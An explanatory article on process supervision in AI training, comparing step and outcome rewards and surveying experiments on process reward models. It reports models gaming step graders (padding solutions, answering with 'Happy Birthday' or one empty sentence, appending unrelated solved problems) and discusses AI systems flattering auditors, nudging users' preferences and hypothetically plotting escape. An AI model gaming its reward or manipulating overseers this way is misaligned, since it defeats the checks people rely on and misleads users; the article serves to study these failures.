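# Objections to process supervision as a route to safe and capable AI

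## What is process supervision, and why was it expected to be safer?

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of the intermediate steps it takes to reach a result. Outcome supervision, the main alternative, trains the system on judgements of the final result only. A step can be a line of reasoning, a subtask or an action, as long as it gets its own judgement. The idea took its present form in 2022 and 2023, when researchers at several AI companies and a small nonprofit argued that supervising steps would make powerful systems easier to understand and less likely to cheat.

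Both kinds of supervision usually work through reinforcement learning. A model tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that picks the next step based on the situation so far. For a language model working on a maths problem, the situation is the problem plus the lines already written, and the step is the next line. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours steps with the highest expected total reward, which is the step's own reward plus later rewards, which are sometimes given less weight. Training can therefore reinforce a step that looks useless when the model takes it, if high rewards tend to follow.

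### One solution, scored twice

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of language models on grade-school arithmetic, includes a problem that shows the difference between the two kinds of supervision. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One model correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer, 12.

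Outcome supervision compares the 12 with the answer key and gives full reward. Training then makes the whole solution more likely, including the nonsense. The study's human annotators instead looked for the first major mistake, which is a line that contains incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every line before the mistake counted as correct, and every line from there on counted as incorrect. By this rule, Tyrion's first line passes, but the second line and the final answer fail, even though the number is right.

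Safety researchers worry about reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as a system getting high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A familiar example is a chatbot that learns to tell users what they want to hear because users rate agreement highly. The reward depends on something easy to check, in this case the user's rating, and not on how the model reached its answer.

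### Three proposals under one name

People have used the name process supervision, or close variants of it, for at least three proposals. These differ in who judges what, and when, and an objection that defeats one can leave another largely unaffected.

In graded reasoning, the model writes out its solution and each line gets a score. The first judges are people, who read finished solutions and mark the lines. Their marks train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to predict what a person would have said, and the PRM then does the scoring on a scale that people could not manage. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. An OpenAI team went much further: Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gathered about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder maths problems. Their labellers could mark a step positive,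 negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The resulting PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of those probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 95% each come out at about 0.60, and a single step at 10% is enough to ruin an otherwise confident solution.

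*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives the fullest statement of task decomposition. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote the essay at Ought, their nonprofit, which was building an AI research assistant. In their approach, people split a large task into small parts that make sense on their own, then supervise each part separately. For example, if someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them, one component clarifies the question and another searches for papers. Others check whether each paper reports a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the person asking, and a last component summarises the papers that pass these checks. Each component learns from human demonstrations and feedback on its own subtask, so nobody has to wait to see whether the advice worked. The system can also split tasks itself, because people can supervise that step too. Ought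 compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

Approval in advance is about actions in the world. It descends from an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described agents that would take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over, rather than pursue a goal. The overseer can be a person, a model, or the two together. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put forward a version in 2022, which Byrnes (2023) reconstructed in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* after a long exchange with him. The system works out its next move while cut off from the internet and from people, then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. In a small fraction of cases, the overseer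 pauses everything and assesses the proposal before anyone carries it out. That assessment is the only training signal, and it applies only to what the system did since its previous step, so what happens after the email goes out never affects the training. Farquhar and colleagues later formalized this arrangement.

The three are easy to confuse, and Byrnes admits he confused them for hours. Karnofsky's version allows a system to brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose an email. Byrnes first assumed that Karnofsky wanted to limit the hidden computation between steps. Graded reasoning would score the brainstorming itself, or at least whatever part of it the model wrote down. Task decomposition would try to break the brainstorming into pieces small enough to leave little room for hidden work.

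### Why people expected it to be safer

The oldest argument that process supervision is safer is that it removes the outcome measure a system could game. Outcome supervision rewards a proxy, because designers cannot write down a measure that fully separates what is good from what merely seems good. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to raise the proxy. Ought argued that if the easiest way is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, systems will sooner or later do so.

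Uesato and colleagues made the argument more precise with the example of an assistant that deals repeatedly with the same users. If its training rewards total reported satisfaction, the assistant may learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the assistant could still nudge them, but higher reported satisfaction later would not increase the reward for the nudge, so training would not select for it. Another option is to keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering, but this works only when somebody can detect the tampering, and a slow shift in what users want is very hard to detect.

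The safety argument depends on graders judging each step independently of where it led. But as Uesato and colleagues note, a person grading an intermediate step may defer to how things turned out and so let the outcome influence the grade. The OpenAI labellers could see the correct final answer, and the team deliberately showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. This hardly matters in maths, because a model cannot tamper with the answer key, but it matters a great deal for an agent acting in the world. Only approval in advance builds this independence into the method.

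A second hope was that people would continue to understand what AI systems do. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, that humans endorse. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March of the same year, Anthropic reasoned that experts would still be able to follow the individual steps, because each step would have to be justified to humans before training encouraged it. Systems would also get no reward for gathering resources or deceiving people along the way, since humans or their stand-ins would mark those steps down when they saw them. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising route to safe and transparent systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities", though it also wanted to find out where the approach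 failed. This hope applies to graded reasoning and task decomposition, but not to approval in advance, which requires people to understand only the proposal and not the thinking behind it.

Process supervision was also expected to catch errors early. On a hard problem, most of a model's attempts contain a mistake, so marking a whole attempt "wrong" provides very little information. Lightman and colleagues point out that step labels show how many of the opening steps were sound and exactly where the first bad one is. This makes credit assignment, the task of working out where an attempt went wrong, much easier. When actions need approval in advance, an overseer who audits a harmful action can see it before it happens.

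The last argument is that process supervision can be used on tasks whose results take years to arrive. Ought's examples include forecasting the long-term consequences of vaccines and making policy decisions, including policy on AI itself. Outcome data for such tasks is hard or impossible to get. It is easy to get for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a brief conversation, so a field that relies on outcome supervision will get good at those first. With process supervision, people can judge the steps of a thirty-year forecast without waiting for the outcome. But they need to know what a good step looks like, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that this is a burden. A program can improve the layout of a computer chip using measurements of power consumption and area, but judging the process requires someone with detailed knowledge of chip design.

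### What the first experiments found

The evidence at the time was much weaker than the argument, and almost all of it came from school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues trained all their models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained one to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision. They gave a second model five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two models performed nearly equally when scored on their most common answer across 96 attempts, with the imitation model getting 22.3% of the problems wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%. The outcome-trained model also needed far less human work, with one to four tokens (word fragments) of labelling per question compared with hundreds for the imitation model.

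The models' reasoning did differ. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% of the imitator's contained at least one bad step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. When a reward model selected the best attempt, the figure was 12.4% for the outcome-trained model and 3.8% for a model trained on human solutions and then on a PRM's choices. These numbers are rough. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step, or as high as 22.8% if only one did.

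The team also trained a second kind of reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Surprisingly, its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. Training the outcome-supervised solver on this model's scores instead of the answer key cut its reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. So sound reasoning required either process feedback or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same result in other domains. In maths a wrong step seldom helps anyone reach the right answer, but manipulating a customer may be a very good way to get a high rating.

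Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found that process supervision worked clearly better even when only the final answer counted. For each of 500 problems, each reward model selected one of 1,860 solutions. The process-trained reward model (PRM) selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome-trained model for 72.4%, while majority voting got 69.6%. The two models had learned from different data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large PRM replacing human labellers, and process supervision again did better. OpenAI concluded that process supervision was safer and did not make models less capable, at least in maths.

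But Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver with the PRM in these experiments. They deliberately left that for later work and used the PRM only to choose among solutions that a fixed model had already written. Used this way, a PRM is exposed to its blind spots only when a sampled solution happens to hit one, whereas a solver trained on the PRM's scores is rewarded for finding them. Uesato and colleagues had trained a solver on a PRM's choices, but for at most five rounds and on school arithmetic, which is an undemanding test of whether a PRM stays reliable when a solver trains on it.

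Process supervision may only shift the incentive to cheat, from fooling a measure of results to fooling whoever judges the steps. Models that train against step graders may learn the graders' mistakes, and human judges miss errors too. Steps that each look valid can lead to a false conclusion. Judging actions before their results are known may fail to prevent some kinds of gaming. The reasoning that people approve may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and supervising it may not shape the model's goals. A system limited to steps its supervisors endorse may never exceed their understanding. A developer racing against competitors may also decide that outcome training works better.

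## Does rewarding steps remove the incentive to game the reward, or move it?

Advocates of process supervision start from the observation that a capable system will find ways to cheat a measure of results. Critics answer that a step score is a measure too, and that a system can cheat it in the same way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A step score is a proxy. It usually rises with the quality of the step, but some person or model assigned it, and people and models make mistakes.
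2. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.
3. Among all the steps a policy could write, some score higher than they deserve.
4. Given enough training, the policy will come across some of these steps, and training will reinforce them.
5. Process supervision therefore replaces an incentive to game the outcome measure with an incentive to game the step score.

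This is Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it) applied to individual steps. Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute for any grader built so far. Premise 4 may not hold, because an overrated step may be so rare that the policy never tries it, or a good step may score just as well and be easier to find. So the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not how strong it is.

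### Each step is an outcome too

Byrnes questioned whether the word "process" belongs in the name, calling the label "almost a shell game". He imagined asking a system to find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to detect their surroundings. The system alternates between thinking and printing a proposed step. The steps look like a process when read in order, but each one comes from thinking that nobody saw, so the overseer could equally well be grading a series of outcomes.

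Byrnes complained that the pitch confused a plan, meaning what developers actually do during training and deployment, with the hope that the printouts will read like sensible engineering and that nothing more dangerous is going on behind them. The system might first think about how to escape onto the internet, then print whatever serves that end. Developers could set traps for such behaviour and penalise the system when it falls into one. Byrnes would count that as at least the beginnings of a plan, but the safety would then come from the traps rather than from scoring the steps.

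The same point applies to graded reasoning, because a language model produces each line through internal computation that no labeller sees, and the label "correct" applies only to the line. On this view, process and outcome supervision differ in how much unseen work happens between judgements. That difference can still matter. Byrnes is open to the idea that a language model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it writes its next character, perhaps too little to devise a plot, and Ought's small subtasks rely on a similar idea.

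Karnofsky's version of approval in advance never depended on people seeing the system's thinking. Byrnes's objection therefore most weakens the claim that people can see what the system is doing. It does much less to weaken the claim that training will stop reinforcing harmful actions that happen to work.

### Circling bicycles and the theory of reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers found problems with step rewards long before language models existed. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly because it rarely reaches the end by chance. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way.

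In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it was rewarded for part of each circle and not punished for the rest.

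*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a 3-point bonus, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point per round trip. With no time limit, it can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 points for every move back removes this incentive, because a round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

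Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close s is to the goal. When a step leads from s to a new situation s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay. Over an episode of n steps, the added rewards come to

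[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of the added rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the policy does. If the final potential is zero, the added rewards give every policy the same total, so the same policy is still best.

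The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the policy is better off choosing the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at the end cancels the shaping reward the policy accumulated on the way.

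Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, when a designer can assume nothing about the task, only the potential form is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the original reward. Other step rewards may be harmless in a particular task, but they carry no general guarantee. A bonus for every step can give the policy a reason to prolong a task. Rewarding each milestone only once stops the policy from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it can still change which route the policy prefers.

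Potential-based step rewards leave the best policy unchanged, which is a problem for safety. If misleading a user is the best way to get a high rating, it is still the best way after someone adds these rewards. The proof that they create no new way of gaming the measure also shows that they remove none of the old ones. Dropping the outcome reward and keeping only the potential differences does not help, because every policy would then get the same total and training would have no basis for choosing between them. Advocates of process supervision want step rewards to change which policy is best, so that the honest one earns the most. To get that, they have to give up the potential-based form, which prevents a policy from collecting extra reward by going in circles.

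The theorem also covers only the best policy, and a system in training is usually far from it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a 2026 paper on navigation, considers an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is the negative of the remaining distance, divided by a fixed maximum. Stepping into lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, so halfway along the path the agent gets about +0.5 for the fatal step, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The best policy still avoids the lava, but the paper predicts more deaths early in training, while the agent is moving almost at random.

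### Where step scores come from

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the labels used to train process reward models (PRMs) into two kinds. Value labels estimate how much a step helps to reach the right final answer, while correctness labels record whether the step is sound in itself. This creates a dilemma for process supervision, because value labels depend on the outcome measure and correctness labels depend on a judge.

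The best-known way to produce value labels is Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random sampling to estimate a quantity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Math-Shepherd* to avoid paying people to read solutions. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they had another language model, the completer, finish the solution from that step eight times. Under "hard" estimation, the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer. Under "soft" estimation, its score is the fraction of attempts that do.

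The method made models better at maths. Training on these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.3% for training with an outcome reward model. But no person or model judged whether the steps were true. The model that wrote "2 days in a day" while counting Tyrion's face masks still reached the correct answer, 12, in its next line, and a completer starting from the same nonsense could easily do so too. One success in eight attempts would be enough to label the line as good.

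Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise, which *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce. But even with a million completions instead of eight, the label would only estimate the chance of success more precisely, and that is not the same as correctness. In maths the two mostly go together. For an assistant whose outcome measure is a customer's rating, a flattering lie may raise the chance of a good rating, and a perfectly accurate value label would then mark the lie as a good step.

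In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba measured how much this matters. After disappointing results with PRMs built from Monte Carlo labels, they compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources, using two tests. The first test was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. Its score, F1, is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and sound solutions. The second was to choose the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted.

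| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, despite using less than a third as much data. The ranking reversed on the answer-only test, although the gaps were small and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to models often reaching correct answers through faulty steps. A PRM that detects the faults gives those solutions lower scores, which hurts its results on a test that scores only answers.

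The contrast between process reward models (PRMs) was starker on solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data caught 3.8% of the errors, while one trained from the same base model on human labels caught 38.2%. Process supervision was supposed to catch these errors, which outcome supervision can't detect because it checks only the final answer. Several publicly available PRMs had also drifted towards grading answers. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time.

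To fix this, they kept only the examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, which discarded about 60% of the data. After they applied the filter to a larger dataset, their final PRM of the same size scored 73.5 on finding errors and caught 53.9% of the wrong steps behind correct answers. This large improvement shows that two flawed sources can correct each other. However, the filter cannot remove mistakes that both sources make, and training a policy against the PRM gives it an incentive to find them.

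Some recent methods try to avoid the dilemma by going back to potentials. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, probes whether the model could answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. The paper cites the shaping theorem to argue that the method is sound, but doesn't claim an exact guarantee, partly because the probe only approximates the value of a situation. Even an exact version would not change which policy is best under the outcome measure.

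*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to a score for the quality of partial reasoning. Because the training algorithm grades whole responses, the differences between successive scores telescope into a single bonus on the finished response, and the steps in between don't need to be scored. The step reward thus becomes a second outcome measure. By Grześ's analysis, a bonus left over at the end can still change which response is best.

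Correctness labels avoid the flaws of the outcome measure, provided the judge ignores where the step led. But they reward whatever convinces the judge. Byrnes accepts that auditing proposals trains a system to output steps that look better than they are. He expects the accompanying explanations to become more elaborate, then manipulative, and to turn into disinformation wherever auditors cannot check the facts.

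### Three ways to add up the steps

A grader that makes only small errors can still create a large incentive to game the reward, depending on how the training method combines its scores. Suppose a grader scores each line of a solution between 0 and 1, and a model is given a hard problem. The model can write a real solution in four lines, including a difficult step that the grader is unsure about. It can add six lines of filler to that solution, such as restating the question. Or it can write one unobjectionable line ("We should think carefully about this problem") and stop.

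| Response | Line scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.30 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Padded solution | the same, plus six lines at 0.98 | 9.18 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| One empty line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the scores favours length, because nearly every harmless line adds almost a full point, so the padded solution gets almost three times the reward of the real one. This is the same problem as the bicycle riding in circles. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *Stop Summation* (2025) both report that language models find this exploit in practice. Averaging the scores removes the reward for length itself, but padding still raises the reward because filler dilutes the effect of the risky line. Taking the minimum ignores filler completely, and *Stop Summation* recommends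 it because the total can never exceed a single step's score. But the reward then depends entirely on the most difficult line, and the safest response is one that contains nothing that could be wrong. The product of the scores, which Lightman and colleagues used to choose between solutions, has the same weakness.

The grader's scores in this example are all defensible. "We should think carefully," for instance, contains no error. But the grader measures only whether a line is wrong, and the designer wanted to know whether it helps.

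The obvious fix is to add a reward for the correct answer. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. With those weights, if only the lowest step score counts, a successful real solution earns 5.60 and the empty line only 0.99. But if the real attempt succeeds less than about 8% of the time, the empty line still has the higher expected reward, even if failed attempts get the same step scores as successful ones. If the step scores are summed instead, the six lines of filler earn 5.88, which is more than the 5 points for a correct answer. And if a system can manipulate the outcome measure, rewarding outcomes also restores the incentive that process supervision was meant to remove.

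Gao and colleagues also tried a subtler fix, which subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The later scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. Training still favours steps that the grader overrates, but it no longer favours adding more of them.

### Is the moved problem a smaller one?

Defenders of process supervision can accept all of this and still reply that gaming a step score is easier to notice. A system may shift what its users want slowly, over hundreds of harmless-looking messages, but a system that games the grader of a single step has to do it within the step being graded. Approval in advance relies largely on this difference. The reply works only if the flaw is visible in the step itself to someone with the overseer's knowledge and time. Anyone who reads a page of filler can see what is wrong with it, but an overseer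 can't tell from the step alone that a claim about an unfamiliar drug is false. Someone also has to read the step, and in graded reasoning a PRM assigns nearly all the scores during training, while people may read only a tiny sample of what it rewards.

Another reply is that step labels carry more information. Liu and colleagues describe this denser feedback as the central advantage of PRMs, and it does help a model learn where a solution went wrong. But it protects against gaming only if the grader's mistakes are fairly independent of one another. If a grader misses one bad step in five and its misses are independent, three bad steps in a row will all get through 0.8% of the time. If all three are of a kind the grader always misses, they will get through every time. Training pushes towards the second case, because it reinforces whichever kinds of bad step the grader keeps missing. Liu and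 colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, but that their advantage is less clear when a model trains on the scores. They suspect that noisy step scores are part of the reason.

The strongest reply is that this kind of gaming does relatively little harm. Karnofsky argued that producing proposals that look better than they are is not the sort of habit that leads a system to escape human control, and Byrnes, who is sceptical of much else about process supervision, was inclined to agree. A system that flatters an auditor to get a high score is a nuisance, but it is far less dangerous than one that has learned to gather money and influence because they help it get results.

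This depends on the habit not spreading beyond the setting where it was trained. Byrnes worried that a system that thinks privately for long stretches would learn to model its auditors in detail, and that this skill might carry over to other kinds of manipulation. It also depends on overrated steps doing little damage when someone carries them out, which is more plausible for a routine email than for a treatment plan.

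Rewarding steps removes the incentive to game the outcome measure only if the step score replaces that measure. Approval in advance does this by design. When developers grade reasoning, though, they often add step scores to a reward for the final result, as Gao and colleagues did. In maths, that reward is hard to game because answers are checked against a key. But an agent trained the same way on customer ratings would have an incentive to game the step grader as well as its original incentive to game the ratings.

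## What happens when models are trained against step graders?

Lightman and colleagues left open what would happen if a model trained on their PRM's scores. Since 2024 several groups have tried this, mostly with small models and on mathematics. Models have learned to pad a solution when the method adds up the step scores, and to write almost nothing when only the worst step counts. Both behaviors can be predicted with simple arithmetic.

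### From padding to "Happy Birthday"

Gao and colleagues observed padding in 2024 when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for each step. The step scores came from a PRM that they built with the *Math-Shepherd* method. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training with the answer reward alone raised this to 30.6%, but with both rewards, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions.

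When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, for example, the model wrote "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96) and so on, without doing any of these things. Later steps shrank to single words, which scored only 0.1 or 0.2. Every positive score still added to the total, which came to 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

Under two standard remedies, dividing the reward by length and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, some artificially padded solutions still scored higher than the real one. Gao and colleagues did better with "clipping", which subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so that good steps receive zero and poor steps receive a negative reward. Combined with their method of subtracting the next step's score, this brought accuracy to 31.4%. The step scores no longer reduced accuracy,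 but they raised it by less than a percentage point over the answer reward alone.

The experiments in *Stop Summation* used a better grader, a PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels that was among the best of its time at finding the first error in a solution. Training still collapsed by update 25 when the training method summed the PRM's scores. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write the planning steps that the PRM scored highly and never start on the solution.

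When only the worst step counted, training went well for more than 200 updates. The model did about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, and needed only about 30% as many updates. Around update 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The model had started to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This kind of PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it can't detect that a harmless opening is the entire solution. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the model eventually learned to exploit it.

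Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable. The resulting model averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone, although one benchmark accounted for about nine-tenths of that lead. When the step scores were given double weight, training of a related model collapsed at update 365, even though the answer checks were still in place. The model had produced some long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and within five updates such responses dominated its output.

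### High scores without correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the answer reward and used only a PRM to score attempts. They trained another small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared two PRMs.

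The first, from the Chinese company Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score for the last step served as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, and the model's solutions became elaborate and fluent, but accuracy peaked at only 3–4%.

The second PRM is the one that Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team built by filtering their labels. It detects errors, and the lowest step score served as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, because the model answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no errors, so the PRM gave it the top score even though it doesn't solve anything.

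With the Skywork grader, the rise in reward could in principle have reflected better reasoning that still fell short of the right answer. To check, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and had a language model reword them without changing the mathematics. If the grader was responding to the reasoning, the scores should have stayed about the same. The averages were:

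| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Model after training | 0.641 |
| Model after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain, and the paper attributes this share to style. Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The trained model had probably picked up phrasing that the grader scored especially highly.

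The other 57% of the gain survived a change of wording, but it shouldn't be credited to better reasoning, because the model still got almost every problem wrong. The model may have learned to make the kinds of mathematical moves that the grader overrates, which would also survive rewording. Other tests in the paper suggest that the graders are sometimes insensitive to major changes in their input. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen grader's scores by just 0.07 on average, and inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the larger Skywork grader's scores by 0.15.

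The experiment was close to a worst case for process supervision. The model was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so it had almost no chance to earn reward by being right. There were only two graders, and training included no reward for correct answers, which could have corrected the model's behavior.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the same Qwen grader to train models of two sizes on easier problems. They compared answer checks with a reward based only on the product of the step scores. The table gives accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and a harder competition set (AMC).

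| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Answer check | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Answer check | 92.3% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Step scores only | 92.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% |

The step scores ruined the smaller model. They barely hurt the larger one, but didn't improve it either. One explanation is that a model that can already solve most of its training problems gets high step scores by solving them, so it has less to gain from tricks. If so, gaming depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and a more capable model could also game the step scores once its developers give it problems at the edge of its ability.

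### A grader that beat the answer key

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for training on a step grader and also documents several ways to game one. Its grader writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The researchers trained it without human labels or an answer key, instead having a larger model check each solution 16 times and labelling each step by majority vote. The finished 14-billion-parameter grader then scored the work of a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 17,000 maths problems.

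At first the reward was the grader's final verdict, and the model learned to append a problem it could solve. One question asked how long a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model answered incorrectly, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, which had nothing to do with the question, and the grader gave the response full marks. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on the test problems then fell almost to zero.

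The second pattern, step inflation, appeared when the reward included the fraction of steps marked correct. For a solution with n steps, of which the grader accepts k, the reward was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where y is 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose a solution fails, with 3 correct steps out of 5. It earns 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the model adds 15 trivial but correct steps, 18 of the 20 steps are correct, and the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36. The solution is as wrong as before.

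GRPO can strongly reinforce padding even though, under this formula, a failed solution never earns more than 0.4 and a successful one earns at least 0.6. It compares attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt fails, and half earn 0.24 while the padded half earn 0.36, training reinforces the padded ones as strongly as it would reinforce correct solutions in a group where half had succeeded. On problems the model can't solve, padding is the only source of these differences, so it is all the model can learn. In one example, the model solved a number-base problem in 19 steps early in training. Later it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, with entire lines devoted to remarks such as that the next task was to convert the numbers.

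A third reward rule produced the opposite behaviour. It gave each step +1 or −1 and divided by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution was worth 0.1. The model put its whole solution inside a single step, which was worth 1. This defeats the purpose of step grading, because one mark covers all the reasoning.

Simple format checks stopped the first trick by withholding the reward unless a response had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With these checks and the grader's final verdict as the reward, the model averaged 47.4% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for RLVR. Some of the benchmarks are small, and the lead on each of the two AIME exams is a single problem. But the model was ahead on all six, and it stayed ahead when Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem. So a model trained against a learned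 grader, with no answer key, can outperform one trained on the correct answers.

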